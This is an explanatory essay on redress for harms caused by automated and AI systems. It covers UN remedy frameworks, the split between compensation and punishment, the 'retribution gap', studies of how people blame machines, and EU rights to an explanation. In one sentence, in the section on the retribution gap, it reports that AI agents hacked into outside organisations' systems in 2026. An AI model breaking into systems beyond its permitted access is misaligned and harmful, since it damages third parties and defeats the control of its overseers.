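# Redress for harms caused by AI and automated systems: restitution, compensation, apologies and guarantees of non-repetition

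## Accountability, remedy and the forms redress can take

Redress means the measures that repair a harm for the people who suffered it. It can be a refund, a payment for losses, medical or legal help, an apology, or a change in the practice that did the damage. Automated systems are software, from a handful of fixed rules to a modern AI model, that makes or shapes decisions without a person deciding each case. They can cause harms such as a stopped benefit, a refused loan, a rejected job application or a false accusation of fraud. Lawyers and UN bodies also use the broader term "remedy", which covers both the procedure for seeking redress and the redress itself. Redress is one part of accountability, which means taking responsibility for one's actions, answering to the people affected, and meeting a standard that others can enforce.

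In Britain, the tax authority, HMRC, ran an anti-fraud programme that stopped families' child benefit because data wrongly showed they had emigrated. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, found that HMRC had not adequately considered the effect on about 23,000 families and had dropped a check against payroll records because it was short of experienced staff, according to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026). The auditors thought HMRC was right to look for innovative solutions and attributed its errors partly to staffing, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026).

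A mother in that position, who never left the country, learns by letter that her payments have ended because she supposedly emigrated. The obvious remedy is to restart the payments and send her the missed months, but she may have fallen behind on the rent in the meantime and paid late fees that the arrears won't cover. The worry may have made her ill, or she may be in a dispute with her landlord that she cannot handle alone. She may also want HMRC to state in writing that she did nothing wrong. Unless somebody restores the payroll check, the same thing can happen again to her and to thousands of others.

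### The right to an effective remedy

The idea that a harmed person can demand redress as a right has a treaty basis in Article 2(3) of the UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*. States that join the Covenant promise an effective remedy to anyone whose Covenant rights they violate, even if the violators were acting in an official capacity. They also promise that a competent authority will decide each claim, that they will develop the possibility of going to court, and that the authorities will enforce any remedy granted.

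The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, explained in *General Comment No. 31* (2004) that a State has not provided an effective remedy unless it makes reparation to the individual, however good its complaints procedure. In the Committee's view, the Covenant generally calls for appropriate compensation, and an ongoing violation has to stop. Failing to investigate an allegation can itself be a breach. By this standard, an appeal would not be enough if an official agreed that the decision was wrong but did nothing further.

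### The Guiding Principles and their three pillars

The Covenant is an agreement among States, but many automated systems belong to companies. An early UN attempt to close that gap was a draft set of Norms that would have given companies the same range of duties directly under international law that States had accepted. Business groups and human rights advocates fought over the draft, few governments supported it, and the UN Commission on Human Rights declined to act on it. In 2005 the Commission instead created the post of a special representative, which went to John Ruggie. After six years of research and 47 international consultations, Ruggie (2011) set out 31 principles in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in June 2011.

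The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights have three pillars. The first is the State's duty to protect people against abuse by third parties, including companies, by taking steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress it. The second is the responsibility of companies to respect human rights, which means avoiding infringing them and dealing with the harm they are involved in. The third is access to remedy, which John Ruggie included because even the most concerted efforts cannot prevent all abuse.

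Two of the principles matter most for redress. Under Principle 22, in the second pillar, a company that finds it has caused or contributed to a harm should provide for or cooperate in its remediation through legitimate processes. Less is expected of a company with a looser connection to the harm. Under Principle 25, which opens the third pillar, States must take appropriate steps, through courts, administration, legislation or other means, to ensure that people harmed by business in their territory or jurisdiction have access to an effective remedy. The change from "should" to "must" is deliberate, or at least fits the law, because States already had binding duties and companies mostly did not.

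Under Principle 22, the responsibility begins when the company itself identifies the harm. Automated systems expose a weakness in this, because a lender that never tests its credit-scoring model for errors may never identify any. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Human rights and transnational corporations and other business enterprises* (2017) partly addresses the problem by saying that identification can also come from outsiders' reports, a company's own complaints channel, or complaints filed with courts and other bodies. These sources help people who know that software harmed them, but do little for an applicant who accepts a refusal without questioning it.

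### Five forms of redress

Neither principle settles what a person should receive. The Working Group noticed that Ruggie had set criteria for good complaint procedures but had not explained what makes a remedy effective, and a sound procedure can still end in a poor result. People turn to two lists for the content of redress. One is in Ruggie's commentary to Principle 25. The other, older and more detailed, is in the UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2006), which the Assembly adopted in December 2005. That text goes back to a study of restitution, compensation and rehabilitation that a UN sub-commission entrusted to Theo van Boven under a 1989 resolution (UN Commission on Human Rights, 2000).

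The table sets the two side by side. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Form | 2005 Basic Principles | Commentary to Principle 25 | Example with an automated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Return to the situation before the violation: liberty, citizenship, home, job, property | Restitution | A delivery platform reinstates a driver whose account its fraud filter closed by mistake |
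| Compensation | Payment for damage that can be assessed economically, including lost earnings, lost opportunities and moral damage | Financial or non-financial compensation | An employer pays an applicant for wages lost after a faulty screening tool rejected her |
| Rehabilitation | Medical and psychological care; legal and social services | Rehabilitation | A welfare agency pays for counselling and debt advice for people whom its software falsely flagged as cheats |
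| Satisfaction | Ending the violation, disclosing the facts, restoring a reputation, public apology, sanctions, commemoration | Apologies; punitive sanctions, criminal or administrative | A police force publicly clears and apologises to a man it arrested on a false face-recognition match |
| Guarantees of non-repetition | Reform of laws, institutions and training; codes of conduct | Prevention of harm through, for example, injunctions or guarantees of non-repetition | A court bars a landlord from using a tenant-scoring tool until the landlord has removed the fault |

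The lists differ in the fourth row. Ruggie has no category called satisfaction. He lists apologies and punitive sanctions separately and does not mention an official finding of the facts or a declaration that clears someone's name, though his list is open-ended and could include both. The General Assembly had already grouped apologies and sanctions under satisfaction. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2024), does the same in its interpretive guide to the third pillar, *Access to remedy in cases of business-related human rights abuse*, although the guide's glossary keeps Ruggie's looser list.

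Whether to classify a fine as satisfaction is mostly a question of labels, but doing so counts a burden on the wrongdoer as something done for the victim. OHCHR concedes that a fine may not be an effective remedy for the people most directly affected. A mother whose benefit was stopped gets no money from a penalty paid to the treasury, though it may give her some sense that somebody took the wrong seriously.

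Sources also differ on what belongs in the fifth row, guarantees of non-repetition. The 2005 measures are mostly reforms of the State, such as civilian control of the armed forces and an independent judiciary, and a court order against a piece of software does not obviously belong among them. OHCHR includes injunctions and changes in corporate practice. The Working Group treats injunctions separately, as preventive remedies that a court can grant before any harm has occurred. In 2004 the Human Rights Committee listed guarantees of non-repetition as an example of satisfaction, but its *Guidelines on measures of reparation under the Optional Protocol* (2016) made them a separate category, general in scope. The later arrangement seems better, because restitution, compensation, rehabilitation and satisfaction go to the person who complained, while a repaired data match also protects other people.

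Restitution and compensation can also overlap. The General Assembly counts lost social benefits among the losses that compensation should cover, so repaying the mother's missing months of benefits could count as either. She should receive that money once, in full, and should still be compensated for the late fees after the arrears are paid.

A person may need several forms of redress at the same time, a combination the Working Group calls a "bouquet of remedies". The Group reasons that a single measure may not repair the whole injury, and that remedies should also prevent new harm and deter the same company and others from repeating it. It thinks a court should be able to offer all of this, but does not expect the same of every complaints body. A company's own complaints desk may manage only repair and prevention, which the Group finds acceptable as long as the rest is available somewhere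 in the country.

### When redress is good enough

OHCHR gives three tests that the outcome of a remedy process should pass.

- **Adequate:** the redress is proportionate and appropriate, given how unlawful or blameworthy the conduct was and how grave the harm.
- **Effective:** it ends whatever gave rise to the abuse, and it puts people in the position they would have held had the abuse not occurred, or as near to that as circumstances allow.
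- **Prompt:** it arrives in good time.

The second test, OHCHR's test of effectiveness, requires more than restitution as the General Assembly defines it. Restitution restores the situation before the violation, while OHCHR's test requires putting the person where they would be now if nothing had gone wrong. The two are nearly the same for a benefit that stopped for a week. If it stopped for two years, the person would otherwise have had two years of payments, perhaps at rising rates, and would not have taken out a loan to cover the gap. Restarting the payment restores the old position but leaves them well short of where they would have been. The test also requires an end to the cause, which no payment can achieve. If HMRC repaid every family but left the faulty check unchanged, the redress would fail that requirement.

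The first test raises a different difficulty, because blame is easiest to judge when a person took the decision. With an automated system, the fault may lie in a choice made months earlier by someone who never saw the case, such as the removal of a payroll check. Such a small lapse can seriously harm many people. OHCHR lists both blame and gravity without ranking them. If low blame could reduce what a badly harmed person receives, the test would be hard to reconcile with the aim of repairing her loss, so gravity should probably carry more weight when deciding what she needs.

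How promptly a remedy is needed depends on the person's circumstances. The Working Group gives the example of a single mother with no other income who wrongly loses her job and needs a remedy sooner than most. Automated systems can help here because the records that spread an error can also show whom it affected. After mistakes by the Student Loans Company and HMRC left about 71,000 British graduates with wrong loan balances, the balances were to be corrected without the graduates having to do anything, according to IBTimes UK's *71,000 Graduates Given Wrong Student Loan Balances After HMRC Error* (2026). This spares people from having to discover and contest the error, although a corrected balance does not by itself cover other losses.

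OHCHR adds that those affected should have a real say in what kind of redress is appropriate and how it reaches them. People differ in what they want. The Working Group observes that for many indigenous communities, neither money nor other land makes up for the loss of ancestral land. Among people whom software has wrongly labelled as fraudsters, some may care most about the money and others about clearing their names.

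It is less clear how far the wishes of the people harmed should decide the remedy. The Working Group holds that remedies must respond to the judgement of those people, but notes that people with little power or information may expect too little, and that some communities may expect more than is reasonable. It therefore also asks what an informed and empowered claimant would think. The Human Rights Committee asks complainants to name the kinds of reparation they want, but does not regard itself as bound or limited by their answers. Consulting people in this way, which gives them influence but not a veto, seems right for automated harm in particular, because people often cannot know how the system treated them or what they lost as a result until someone tells them.

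### What binds companies and what binds States

The Guiding Principles do not give people a claim they can take directly to court against a company. Ruggie wrote into them that they create no new obligations in international law, and he kept companies' responsibility separate from legal liability, which national law largely defines. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's model cannot sue under Principle 22 and needs a rule of national law, such as one on discrimination, data protection or consumer rights. The principles carry some weight because, as OHCHR points out, legislators, judges and companies increasingly refer to them, but a reference in a company's policy does not entitle anyone to payment.

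The Covenant does not bind the bank directly either. The Human Rights Committee states explicitly that the Covenant's obligations bind States and have no direct effect between private parties. However, a State can violate the Covenant by failing to take proper care to prevent, punish, investigate or redress harm caused by private parties. The international route to redress from a company is therefore through the State's laws, courts and regulators.

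The Basic Principles are also limited in scope. The General Assembly adopted them for gross violations of human rights and serious violations of the laws of war, and they include provisions on searching for the disappeared and reburying the dead. A wrong benefit decision is far from such abuses, but there is still good reason to use the five categories for ordinary cases. The Assembly left the right to a remedy for all other violations intact, the Human Rights Committee applies the same five categories to Covenant complaints in general, and the Working Group applies them to harm caused by businesses. But the Assembly also said the Principles create no new legal obligations, so the categories are best read as a vocabulary for what redress can contain, not as an entitlement to all five.

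A government that harms people with its own system owes redress under its own human rights obligations, not under Principle 22, which concerns business enterprises. The Human Rights Committee holds that any branch or level of public authority can engage the State's responsibility, and that the executive cannot escape that responsibility by pointing to another branch. Buying the software from a contractor does not change this, because States keep their human rights obligations when they hand services to private firms, according to Ruggie's commentary to Principle 5. A firm that contributed to the harm may also have its own responsibility.

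The mother's claim under Article 2(3) is weaker than it first appears, however, because the article protects only the rights in that Covenant, and the right to social security is in its companion treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. To rely on Article 2(3), she would have to show more than a mistake about her benefit, such as discrimination in how the data match selected families or an unlawful intrusion into her privacy. Her quickest way to the money is probably an ordinary appeal against the decision under national law.

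## How redress differs from punishment

Redress aims to repair the harmed person's loss, while punishment imposes a burden on the wrongdoer, either because the wrong deserves it or to discourage a repeat. An appeal might get the mother her missing child benefit, but it would not punish the officials who dropped the payroll check, and disciplining them would not pay her rent.

| | Redress | Punishment |
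|---|---|---|
| Aim | Repairing the harm | Condemning the wrong and discouraging repeats |
| Who receives what | The harmed person receives money, a restored benefit, help or an apology | The wrongdoer bears a burden, and the treasury usually keeps any fine |
| What sets the amount | The size of the harm | The gravity of the wrong |
| Whether fault matters | Sometimes for whether anyone owes redress, rarely for how much | Usually, both for whether to punish and for how severely |

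Redress and punishment overlap in some cases. Courts in the United States and some other common-law countries can order punitive damages on top of compensation, partly as a deterrent. The claimant receives the money, as with redress, but the amount depends largely on how serious the wrong was, as with punishment. Fault also matters in redress, because many compensation claims fail unless the claimant shows that the defendant was careless. However, a very careless defendant normally owes the same compensation as a slightly careless one.

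### A fine and compensation in the same case

Suppose a company's hiring tool unlawfully rejects 1,000 applicants and each loses €1,500, for a combined loss of €1.5 million. A regulator can fine the company €2 million, and a court can order it to compensate everyone in full. The next table shows where each party stands compared with the day before the company switched the tool on, ignoring legal costs and anything the company saved by using the tool.

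| Outcome | Each applicant | All applicants together | Company | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine alone | −€1,500 | −€1.5 million | −€2 million | +€2 million |
| Compensation alone | €0 | €0 | −€1.5 million | €0 |
| Both | €0 | €0 | −€3.5 million | +€2 million |

The €2 million fine is larger than the applicants' combined losses, but if the company pays only the fine, each applicant is still €1,500 short. If it pays only compensation, the applicants get their money back, but the company pays no penalty for breaking the law.

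The two sums also depend on different facts. If emails showed that managers knew about the unlawful rejections and kept the tool running, the regulator would have good reason to raise the fine, but the applicants' losses would still be €1.5 million. If the tool had rejected only ten people before someone stopped it, compensation would drop to €15,000, while the fine for knowingly running it might fall much less.

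A fine can reduce the money available for redress. If the company has only €2.5 million and pays the €2 million fine first, €500,000 remains for the 1,000 applicants, or €500 each. If it pays the applicants first, they recover the full €1.5 million they are owed and the regulator collects €1 million, half its fine. A legislature could protect redress by ranking victims ahead of the treasury, or by passing the fine on to them, in which case the fine would function as redress regardless of what the statute called it.

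### Punitive sanctions as a remedy

In Question 12 of its guide to the third pillar, OHCHR explains that remedy and accountability overlap but are not the same. A fine that is not an effective remedy for the applicants can still show the public that the company has been held accountable. Accountability can also be broader than remedy, because it can also aim to maintain a society's common standards and values. If the hiring company paid each applicant €1,500 in return for silence, the applicants might have nothing left to claim. But the public would never learn that the company broke the law, and other employers would have less reason to check their own tools.

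Despite that gap, Ruggie's commentary to Principle 25 counts punitive sanctions as remedies. There is a decent case for this, based on vindication and deterrence. OHCHR reasons that holding a company to account can give people the satisfaction of knowing that somebody has established the facts, recognised the wrong and imposed an appropriate punishment, and that this can help restore their dignity. An applicant whom the tool rejected because of her ethnicity may care more about that than about €1,500. The prospect of criminal or administrative penalties can also discourage other companies from causing similar harm, and OHCHR regards preventing future harm as a potentially vital element of an effective remedy.

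But both benefits are uncertain for the person who was harmed. Deterrence mostly protects future applicants. Vindication depends on whether she wants the company punished, whether she hears about the penalty, and whether the penalty concerns the wrong she suffered. A fine for poor record-keeping would not show that her rejection was unlawful, but a published finding could, even without a fine. A government might also count its fines, report that it has provided remedies, and leave the victims with nothing. The better reading is that a sanction can add to a remedy but cannot replace one when people have lost money, jobs or benefits.

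### How courts have separated the two

International lawyers usually start with the *Chorzów Factory* judgment of 1928. Poland had taken over a German-owned nitrate factory at Chorzów in Upper Silesia, and Germany claimed reparation before the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. The Court held that reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act" and re-establish the situation that would probably have existed without it. A State in Poland's position therefore owes restitution or, where that is impossible, its value in money, plus damages for any remaining loss. OHCHR's test of an effective remedy closely resembles this formula. The formula does not depend on how blameworthy the wrongdoer was, and it gives no ground for paying more than is needed to wipe out the consequences.

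In *Velásquez Rodríguez*, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights refused to award punitive damages. It had held Honduras responsible in 1988 for the 1981 disappearance of Manfredo Velásquez, a Honduran student, and lawyers for the victim's side then asked for punitive damages because the violations were so serious. In its 1989 judgment on compensation, the Court read the words "fair compensation" in the American Convention on Human Rights as compensatory and not punitive. It held that the exemplary damages awarded by some national courts were not part of international law at that time. The Court ordered Honduras to pay the family for lost income and emotional suffering. It also recalled the State's duty to investigate the disappearance and punish those directly responsible, but the need for punishment did not increase the family's award.

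The EU Court of Justice has taken the same approach to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation. In Case C-300/21, Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings from social and demographic criteria. A man whom the algorithm linked to a particular party was offended and claimed €1,000 for his upset. The Court ruled in May 2023 that a person must have suffered damage to be compensated for a breach, but that the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness. It said that compensation is full and effective if it covers all of the damage, and that punitive damages are not required. The Court contrasted this with administrative fines, which are essentially punitive and can be imposed even if no one has suffered damage.

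Case C-667/21, decided in December 2023, concerned a German medical service for health insurers that had assessed the fitness for work of one of its own employees. The employee claimed €20,000 over its handling of his health data. The Court held that liability under Article 82 depends on fault, but that the organisation in charge of the data has to prove it was not at fault. If it cannot, the seriousness of its fault does not affect the compensation. In the hiring tool example, an applicant with a valid Article 82 claim for €1,500 receives €1,500 whether the company made a small mistake or broke the rules on purpose, although the regulator would consider intent when setting a fine.

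### Corrective and retributive justice

The distinction these courts drew rests on two ideas of justice. Corrective justice requires someone who has wrongfully caused another person a loss to make it good. Aristotle described a judge who treats the wrong as an inequality between the two people and restores equality. Retributive justice concerns what the wrongdoer deserves. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher describes retributivism as the view that people should suffer some harm or setback in proportion to their wrongdoing, because they deserve to.

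Redress and punishment can each be due without the other, even when no machine is involved. A gunman who misses may deserve prison although his target has no injury to repair. A manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution may still have to pay for an injury from a defective product. A public fund that pays victims also provides redress, although the taxpayers who finance it neither caused the loss nor deserve blame.

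### The retribution gap

Danaher argues that autonomous machines will separate redress from punishment much more often. When a drunk driver hits a pedestrian, the same person causes the injury, deserves the blame, pays the damages and goes to prison. When a machine acts with little human control, it may cause the injury but be incapable of deserving blame, and its makers may not have intended or expected what it did.

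Danaher thinks the gap in compensation is fairly easy to close. The gap arises because negligence law often requires the harm to have been reasonably foreseeable, and a system that learns can behave in ways its maker could not foresee. Lawmakers can impose strict liability, which does not require the claimant to prove fault. They can also make one party answer for another's conduct, as employers do for employees, or pay victims from a social insurance fund. A court or fund can then compensate the victim even if it finds nobody to blame.

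Retributive punishment must fall on someone who deserves it, so it cannot simply be assigned to whoever has money or insurance, as compensation can. Danaher argues that machines will create a "retribution gap", in which people want retribution but nobody is an appropriate subject of it. People who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment, and machines will cause more harm as they take on more activities. But the machines are unlikely to have the beliefs, intentions and moral understanding that blame requires. Their makers will often be poor targets too, because they did not intend the harm and were not reckless about it, and because large teams share whatever blame remains.

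Danaher supports the claim about human psychology with experiments in which people punish those who break group norms, even when doing so leaves the punishers worse off. He cites research by the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, who found that people base punishment more on blameworthiness and the seriousness of the wrong than on deterrence. He also points to the 2008 financial crisis, when fining banks did not satisfy people who wanted individual bankers to suffer.

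A strict retributivist would say that if nobody deserves punishment, punishing nobody is consistent with retributive justice. Danaher accepts this, but worries that people frustrated by the lack of punishment may blame scapegoats or lose trust in the legal system. He also sees an opportunity for reformers who would rather reduce harm than exact retribution.

Danaher limits his argument to highly autonomous robots, but the same mismatch can arise with very simple software. He argues that retributive blame requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, so ordinary negligence is not enough. An official who drops a check of payroll records because her team is short of staff may have been only negligent. Her department could then owe redress to thousands of families even if no one deserved punishment by Danaher's standard.

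One objection to the argument is that people might simply blame the machine. Danaher replies that this would be self-deception, and that companies would have an incentive to build machines that draw blame away from them. Another objection is that a company's senior managers could be treated like military commanders, who answer for their troops' crimes. Danaher sees some promise in this but warns that it could be unfair, citing General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed after the Second World War for crimes by troops with whom he had allegedly lost contact. He also worries that such a strict rule might hold back useful machines, such as safer cars.

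Other replies place the responsibility on human choices. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2020) summarises several. Deborah Johnson holds that responsibility gaps will arise only if designers choose to allow them. Henrik Skaug Sætra holds that people who deploy systems they neither understand nor control are responsible for that decision. Steven Kraaijeveld argues that people can control their retributive intuitions, so the law need not satisfy every urge to punish.

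The point about deployment is persuasive for hiring tools and benefit checks, since an organisation chose to rely on them and could have tested them first. It is also getting stronger for advanced AI. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, note that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations' systems in 2026, and a developer that releases a similar agent now will find it harder to claim that such behaviour was unforeseeable. Still, carelessly deploying a machine that kills someone is a lesser wrong than killing intentionally, so some of Danaher's gap remains. The lesser wrong does not by itself mean that the victim's family should receive less redress.

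### Whom people want to punish

Danaher's claim about what people want can be tested. Lima and colleagues recruited 3,315 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and repeated the study with a demographically representative sample of 244. Each participant read about a harmful act in medicine or war. The agent that committed it was an AI program, a robot or a human, and was described as either supervised or completely autonomous. Participants then rated the agent's responsibility, the punishment it deserved and its awareness of what it had done, on a four-point scale from 0 to 3. They also gave these ratings for other parties who could be liable under existing law, such as the manufacturer.

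They gave the machines an average of 1.42 for punishment, against 2.41 for humans, even though they thought the machines were barely aware of their actions (0.54, against 1.92 for humans). On a separate scale from −2 to 2, they mostly denied that punishing a machine would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter it from future offences (−0.75). They were more inclined to think it could learn from its wrongs (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need in order to pay a victim.

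These results support Danaher's view that people want to punish machines even when they see little point in it. They fit less well with the idea that people will have no human to punish. Lima and colleagues found that participants held all the associated parties responsible and deserving of punishment to a similar degree. When the machine was fully autonomous, they judged its supervisor less harshly but the other parties more harshly. Danaher could reply that the participants were wrong to blame those parties, and a survey cannot settle whether they were. The study covered only medicine and war, where the stakes are unusually high, and people may feel differently about a rejected job application.

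*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) later examined discrimination, which is closer to the hiring example, in three studies with 1,153 participants in total. When an AI system gave a plainly discriminatory explanation for its decision, citing, for example, the person's race or gender, participants blamed its developers and users more but did not blame the system more. How much they blamed the system depended mainly on whether they thought a machine was suitable to blame.

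Punishment may not satisfy the people harmed. Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (2026), found in a series of experiments that people punish machines but feel less sense of justice afterwards than when they punish humans. Punishing a human instead may not help. Ungless, Horne and Ross, in *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which the legal response to an AI harm leaves victims and the public dissatisfied. They cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan's argument that victims cannot simply choose to take satisfaction from the punishment of someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering. They also stress that there is little research on what would satisfy victims, so the size of the gap is unknown. For now, this evidence weakens the vindication argument for treating sanctions as remedies, at least where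 the sanction falls on the machine.

The public separates damages from punishment less sharply than the EU Court of Justice does. *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (Lima, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues, 2023) asked 572 people how much developers and users should pay in legal damages in 37 scenarios. Participants expected both to pay, and developers to pay more. The sums varied with how morally wrong the act seemed and whether there was a victim. Under Article 82, by contrast, worse conduct does not increase the compensation.

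Blame can also reduce what a victim receives. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 199 US participants acted as jurors and divided fault for harms involving generative AI among the victim, the company deploying the system, its user and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both their cases, 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked all participants to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, part of its share moved to the victim or the user instead of the company, and the victim's share rose in 40 of them. Some of this shift occurred because removing the AI's share raised everyone else's proportionally. After allowing for that, the shift remained in 26 of 95 judgments, 13 of which involved the victim.

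One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted her share of the fault, she could recover $75,000 under the final division. Under the first, she could recover $90,000 if the company also paid the AI's share. In a state that bars any claimant who is even slightly at fault, she would receive nothing in either case.

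Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable, so that a victim could collect everything she is owed from whichever of them can pay. That would help when blame shifts to a user with no money, but not when it shifts to the victim, because the court would still reduce her damages by her own share of the blame. Adding the machine's share to the company's, as courts attribute an employee's fault to the employer, would deal with both problems.

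## Who owes redress for an automated system, and how people can claim it

An applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects usually knows only the employer's name. But a vendor may have sold the employer the tool, a developer may have provided the AI model inside it, and a supplier may have provided some of the model's training data. Under the Guiding Principles, what each company owes her depends on how closely it was involved in the harm, so she has to find out enough about that involvement to make a claim.

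### Three degrees of involvement

Principle 13 distinguishes three kinds of involvement. A company causes a harm if its own acts or omissions bring it about. It contributes if it causes the harm alongside others, or if it enables or encourages someone else to cause it. It is directly linked if it neither caused nor contributed to the harm, but a business partner caused the harm in connection with the company's operations, products or services.

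| Involvement | What the company should do about the harm | Redress under Principle 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | Stop it | Provide redress or cooperate in providing it |
| Contributing | Stop its own part and press the others to stop theirs | Provide redress or cooperate in providing it |
| Directly linked | Press its business partner to stop, and consider ending the relationship | None required, though the company may choose to help |

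Whether a company owes redress therefore depends on whether it contributed to the harm or was only directly linked to it. In 2017, commenting on a paper by a group of banks, Ruggie described the boundary between the two as a continuum and named three factors that affect a company's position on it: how far the company enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, how far it knew or should have known about it, and how good its efforts to reduce it were. So a company's position can change over time. If a vendor learns that its tool screens out disabled applicants and keeps selling it unchanged, it becomes harder to describe the vendor as merely linked to the harm.

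### Four companies behind one hiring tool

Suppose a data supplier sells career histories from firms that rarely promoted women who had taken a career break. A developer trains a general-purpose language model on these histories and much other data. A vendor builds the model into a product that scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and an employer automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60. A qualified woman with a two-year gap in her CV scores 55 and is rejected.

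The employer has caused the harm, because it chose the tool, set the cut-off and turned her down. The Working Group on Business and Human Rights says in the UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) that businesses of any size must respect human rights, including when they use AI systems that others developed. Some organisations deny that they are responsible. The Group cites Spain's national football league, which faced a fine for allegedly failing to assess data protection risks before introducing biometric identification in stadiums, and which replied that it was not responsible for processing the biometric data.

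The vendor probably contributed, since it designed the product to sort applicants and could have tested how the score treats career breaks. Vendors tend to answer that they supply a tool and employers make the decisions. In July 2024 a federal court in California declined to dismiss a discrimination case on that ground. It let a job applicant's claim against Workday, which makes recruitment software, go ahead on the theory that employers had made Workday their agent by giving it part of their traditional role in screening.

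The data supplier's responsibility depends largely on what it knew. If it sold a general archive, it is at most directly linked to the harm. If it knew how few women with career breaks had advanced and sold the histories as a guide to who makes a good employee, it contributed to the harm.

The developer's responsibility is the hardest to classify. It chose neither the score nor the cut-off, it cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and the career histories were a small part of its training data. But only the developer can retrain the model, and a bias in one popular model can affect applicants at many employers. The UN human rights office's B-Tech project, which applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies, accepts that a company can contribute to harm through decisions about design, promotion and sale that make harm by a user more likely. A developer therefore cannot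 claim that it is only ever linked to harm, although this does not settle how poor a design must be to count as a contribution.

Ruggie's factors suggest that a developer has contributed to the harm if it advertises its model for recruitment, or if it has seen tests revealing the bias and done nothing. A developer that tested for bias, warned vendors and fixed what it found would be at most linked to the harm, even if some bias remained.

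The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, requires a vendor and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply with the Act. For hiring tools, this requirement starts on 2 December 2027. If an employer instead turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking CVs, the employer takes on the legal duties of the system's provider. The chatbot's maker must help with documents and known faults, unless it had clearly specified that its system should not be converted to a high-risk use. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave most of the duties with the employer, which knows less about the model than its maker does.

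*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how responsibility gets lost in AI supply chains. The company using a system blames an update to the underlying model, the model's provider blames the customer's integration, and the harmed person is sent from one support desk to the next. Large providers can also insist on contract terms that disclaim responsibility, because their customers have few alternatives. Those terms do not bind a job applicant who signed nothing with the provider, but they can leave her with a claim against a small employer that cannot pass the cost on to the provider.

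### Finding out that software was involved

A job rejection email rarely mentions a score or the software behind it. The Working Group calls this lack of transparency a key obstacle to remedy. It also found that businesses struggle to understand how their use of AI could affect human rights, so asking the employer may not help. The Group recommends public registers of the AI systems that companies and public bodies use. It also wants people to receive notice before an organisation deploys a system and when the system affects their rights.

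The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to tell people about decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An employer might try to avoid this duty by having a recruiter click "reject" on each low score. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving the score relies on it heavily.

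The AI Act contains a broader duty to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Its listed high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. But the 2026 amendments postponed this part of the Act, so the duty will apply to those uses only from 2 December 2027.

### Getting an explanation

People often need an explanation of an automated decision before they can claim compensation or go to court, according to the Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025). The strongest support for claimants comes from the EU Court of Justice's February 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Case C-203/22. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances too weak.

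The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it could be informative to show how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the hiring example, the employer might tell the applicant that she would have scored 68 without the gap in her CV, which would give her a reason to complain and some evidence.

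Companies often resist such requests by citing trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that does so must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. A person can ask the organisation using a listed high-risk system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be fully automated, so a job applicant could still ask for an explanation if a recruiter approved the decision. However, the right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch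 research programme, argues that it may have limited practical impact alongside the GDPR. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, wants explanations to be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026).

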